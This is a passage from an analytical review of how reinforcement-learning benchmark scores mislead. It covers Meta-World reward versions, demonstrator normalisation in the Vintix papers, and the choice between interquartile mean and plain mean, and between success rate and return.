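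Three of the methods differ mainly in how tasks share a network. Soft Modularization learns which parts of the network each task should use. PaCo combines a shared set of parameters with some that belong to each task, and MOORE keeps a shared set of features that it forces to differ from one another. The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE. All figures are success rates in per cent.

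| Method | MT10, published | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, published | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |

Soft Modularization ranks last by a wide margin in the published MT10 scores, but its score comes from the V1 reward, while PaCo and MOORE used V2. When all the methods use V2, Soft Modularization ranks first at 84.9, followed by MOORE at 83.2 and PaCo at 73.6. It also ranks first when they all use V1.

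MOORE's published lead over Soft Modularization was 16.9 points. Moving Soft Modularization to V2 raises its score by 13.5 points, which removes most of that lead. The rest disappears because MOORE scored 5.5 points lower in the new runs than in its own paper. Soft Modularization now leads by 1.7 points, which is too small a difference to show that it is the better method, but there is no longer any sign that MOORE is far ahead.

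The paper reports some of these results inconsistently. PaCo's published MT10 score is 85.4 in the table but 71.6 elsewhere, and the lower score would put it just behind Soft Modularization in the original ranking. MOORE's new MT50 score appears as both 65.3 and 72.0. The first figure puts it level with Soft Modularization, which matches the text, and the second puts it six points ahead. According to the text, V1 hurts performance more on MT50 than on MT10, but all three methods in the table lose less on MT50. None of this affects the main finding on MT10, which depends on the scores of Soft Modularization and MOORE.

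Earlier results had suggested that Meta-World had changed. The published success rates for PCGrad, a method that adjusts the updates for two tasks when they pull the network in opposite directions, were 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50. McLean and colleagues got only 70.5% and 45.8%, and they note that Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau had reported similarly low results in 2021. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. Yang and colleagues, who introduced Soft Modularization in 2020, were among those who distinguished the "fixed" and "conditioned" versions mentioned earlier. So some researchers knew that "Meta-World" could refer to more than one version of the benchmark, but the scores continued to circulate without version labels.

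### Why RL² suffered and MAML did not

On ML10 and ML45, which test new task families, changing the rewards from V1 to V2 affected only RL². McLean and colleagues found no statistical difference between MAML under V1, MAML under V2 and RL² under V2. RL² under V1 did much worse, about as badly as in the original conference paper. MAML therefore appears to generalise better than RL² under V1, but about equally well under V2.

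Their explanation depends on how the two methods use rewards. Both implementations compare the reward that followed an action with a baseline prediction and reinforce actions that did better than predicted, without relying on a Q-function. The baseline is a linear function refitted to each batch of experience, so it adjusts immediately to rewards of any size. This would protect both methods from V1's large rewards, but RL² also receives the last reward as an input, which is how it learns about the task during a trial. Under V1 this input can be 1,200, while the gripper's coordinates are mostly below 1. Networks generally train poorly on inputs of such different sizes, and the implementation did not rescale the reward.

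This explanation is plausible, but McLean and colleagues present it as likely and did not test it separately. Dividing the reward input by a constant while changing nothing else would show whether it is right. If it is, the problem extends to any in-context agent that learns from rewards, because such an agent has to read them as inputs.

The Vintix comparisons at least avoid this problem. The demonstrators for JAT and both Vintix models have returns below 1,000 over 100 steps on every Meta-World task, which is consistent with V2's maximum reward of 10 per step. Under V1, a single solved step of pick-and-place would earn more than 1,000.

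### When the demonstrator changes

A normalised score depends on the demonstrator as well as the agent. If a random policy earns 0 and a model earns 300, the model's normalised score is 1.5 against a demonstrator that earns 200 and 0.75 against one that earns 400.

Polubarov and colleagues took most of their Meta-World demonstrators for the first Vintix model from JAT, but found seven of them too noisy or too weak. They trained new ones for pulling a coffee mug, pushing a coffee mug, pushing an object back, picking an object out of a hole, inserting a peg, disassembly and soccer. They normalised Vintix's returns with the new demonstrators, but copied the scores of JAT and REGENT from papers that had used the old ones.

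The disassembly task shows how misleading this can be. REGENT scores 2.24 and Vintix scores 1.00, but REGENT may have scored higher only because it was measured against a much weaker demonstrator. JAT scores 0.17 with a spread of 3.91, which is suspiciously large and suggests that the old demonstrator was hardly better than random. If JAT's raw returns varied about as much as a random policy's, which have a spread of 6.8, the old demonstrator beat the random policy by less than 2 points. The new one beats it by 487. On that assumption, REGENT's 2.24 would be about 4 points of return above random, or 0.01 on the new scale.

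Reference scores can also change without any retraining. On reaching around a wall, the first Vintix scores 0.98 and Vintix II scores 1.2. But the demonstrator that sets the reference earned 748 in the first paper and 602 in the second, so the scores correspond to returns of about 736 and 691, and the older model collected more reward. Polubarov and colleagues say the new demonstrator scores agree with the old ones to within one standard deviation, but this gap of 146 is slightly larger than the spread in either paper. The goals differed between the two evaluations. If that explains the gap, even the raw returns are not quite comparable.

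In both papers, Polubarov and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that stronger demonstrators lower their own normalised scores, so any bias works against them. They add that they want to measure how closely an agent matches its demonstrator, not how much reward it collects. The first argument can be checked for the original Vintix by leaving out the seven tasks. These are plain averages of the published cold-start scores for Vintix and the copied scores for the other two:

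| Agent | All 45 training tasks | 38 tasks with unchanged demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Vintix | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| REGENT | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JAT | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The order stays the same and the gaps barely change, so the new demonstrators do not explain Vintix's lead. The second argument is weaker because an agent that perfectly matches a poor demonstrator gets the same score as one that perfectly matches a good one. That is fine for studying imitation but not for deciding which agent is better at the task.

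### When the random policy is the problem

Normalised scores near 1 can be just as misleading. For the held-out aircraft problem in Controlgym, Polubarov and colleagues give returns of −67,000 for a random policy and −0.5 for the demonstrator. An agent with a return of −670 would have a normalised score of 0.99, although its cost would be more than 1,300 times the demonstrator's. The table rounds scores to one decimal place, so an agent with a reported score of 1.0 could be even further from the demonstrator.

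Vintix II's scores of 1.0 on problems like this show that it keeps the system under control, but not that it does so nearly as well as the demonstrator, which the same score might show in Meta-World. A score based on the ratio of the agent's cost to the demonstrator's would be much more informative here.

### Copying scores or rerunning the baselines

McLean and colleagues argue that copying numbers from earlier papers helped prolong the confusion over reward versions, and that researchers should run their own baselines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case, from a test in which agents learn Atari games from about two hours of play. An algorithm called CURL had seemed to beat an older one called DER, but CURL's score was based on maximum scores during evaluation, while the usual practice is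 to report performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, its score was far higher than CURL's reported result.

Researchers who rerun a competitor's method may tune it less carefully than their own. McLean and colleagues reduced this risk by using each method's published settings and checking its results against the published scores, which they could roughly reproduce for most methods but not for PCGrad. Their experiments also needed fairly little compute, taking about 6 hours for MT10 and 25 for MT50 on one A100 graphics processor. Retraining a model the size of Vintix II, which has 928 million parameters and needed eight H100s, would be much harder for another group.

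Often, though, it would be enough to rerun the *evaluation* with the older agent's released weights. Where only the demonstrator differs, publishing raw returns would let anyone put both agents on one scale without running anything.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues object to combining task scores with a plain mean because a few tasks with extreme scores can dominate it. The median can be too insensitive, since an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting it. It is also unreliable with few training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results, and found that a dependable median would take 50 to 100 runs, compared with the three to ten in most papers.

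They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which averages the middle half of the pooled scores from all runs on all tasks. In their experiments it varied much less from sample to sample than the median did. They recommend publishing it with confidence intervals and plots of the full score distribution, which would show the failures that this mean leaves out.

Those failures are easy to lose in a small test set. If one task out of four fails completely, all its scores fall in the bottom quarter and disappear. Vintix II has only three held-out tasks in Controlgym:

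| Held-out task | Cold start | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cable | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Schrödinger equation | −4.5 | 1.0 |
| **Mean** | −0.83 | 1.0 |
| **Median** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With demonstrations, the model scores 1.0 on all three tasks, so the 100% that Polubarov and colleagues report for the domain is accurate whichever average is used. From a cold start, the median is still 1.0, but the mean is below the level of a random policy. The interquartile mean lies in between because it discards only the lowest quarter of scores, while the failed task supplies a third. That task's best runs therefore remain and make up a sixth of the scores averaged. If those runs scored −3, for example, the result would be (5 × 1.0 − 3) / 6, or 0.33.

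The paper counts Controlgym among the eight domains where a cold start does about as well as a prompted run, although its Schrödinger task is one of the clearest examples in the study of a task where demonstrations help.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the nine Controlgym training tasks. From a cold start, Vintix II scores −17.5 on one of them, another aircraft problem. This pulls the mean down to −1.14, while the interquartile mean is about 0.98. The paper accordingly describes the model as close to the demonstrator in this domain from the first episode. An engineer would want to know that the model works on most of these systems and fails very badly on one, and couldn't learn that from either average alone.

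The choice of average may even have decided the comparison between Vintix II and REGENT on Meta-World's training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 85% for Vintix II and a lead of 3% over REGENT, which implies about 82% for REGENT. In the task scores that the first Vintix paper lists for REGENT, 0.82 is the *plain* mean. The interquartile mean of those scores is 0.87. Calculating both averages for both agents gives:

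| Tasks included | Average | Vintix II, cold start | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | Mean | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| All 45 | Interquartile mean | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 38 with unchanged demonstrators | Mean | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 38 with unchanged demonstrators | Interquartile mean | 0.91 | 0.91 |

REGENT is ahead or level in every row. Vintix II leads only if its interquartile mean is compared with REGENT's plain mean. The reported lead may not have come from this comparison, because the REGENT figures in the two papers might come from different runs, but it is hard to reproduce in any other way from the published task scores.

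The lower half of the table also gives some support to the complaint about stronger demonstrators, since leaving out the seven retrained tasks cuts REGENT's lead in the plain mean from 0.11 to about 0.03. But the demonstrators can explain only part of that drop, because Vintix II scores 0.0 on four of those tasks, and an agent that earns hardly more than a random policy usually scores close to zero against any demonstrator.

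Gaps of two or three points would be uncertain even with consistent averages. Vintix II's scores come from four seeds, which appear to be four evaluations of one trained model. The spread between them measures how much scores vary between evaluations, but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained. The ten seeds in Meta-World+ are separate training runs, so their spread includes both kinds of variation.

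### Success rate or return?

McLean and colleagues could compare agents trained on the V1 and V2 reward functions only because they scored both by success rate, which measures whether the object ended up in the right place, regardless of the reward function. If they had used returns, one agent's score might have been a hundred times the other's for the same behaviour.

The two measures can also disagree about which agent is better. In the earlier example, the demonstrator solves a task at step 20 of 100 and earns 820, while a slow agent solves it at step 80 and earns 280. A third agent that grips the object but never moves it to the goal could earn 5 per step for holding it, for a return of 500. If a random policy earns 100, the normalised scores are 0.25 for the slow agent and 0.56 for the one that never finishes, but their success rates are 100% and 0%. The exact numbers are invented, but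 this is a realistic risk in Meta-World because V2 rewards intermediate achievements such as holding an object.

Both Vintix papers report the models' normalised returns but not their success rates, although Polubarov and colleagues used success rates to decide which Meta-World demonstrators to replace. They say that some demonstrators remained unstable after retraining. The peg-insertion demonstrator has an average return of 314 with a spread of 153, which suggests that it sometimes fails. A model that matches that average scores 1.0 and presumably fails about as often.

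Success rate has drawbacks too. It gives no credit for partial progress, so an agent that has learned most of a task looks the same as one that has learned nothing. It is also noisy, because each episode is recorded only as a success or a failure. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its measured rate over 50 episodes will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Many tasks, such as running in MuJoCo or saving energy in a building, have no natural definition of success.

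For those tasks return is the only practical choice, but agents can be scored on a different reward from the one they learned from. Polubarov and colleagues trained demonstrators for the Industrial-Benchmark on two versions of its reward, the standard one and one based on the change in reward from step to step. They scored both sets of demonstrators on the standard reward, and those trained on the changes did better.
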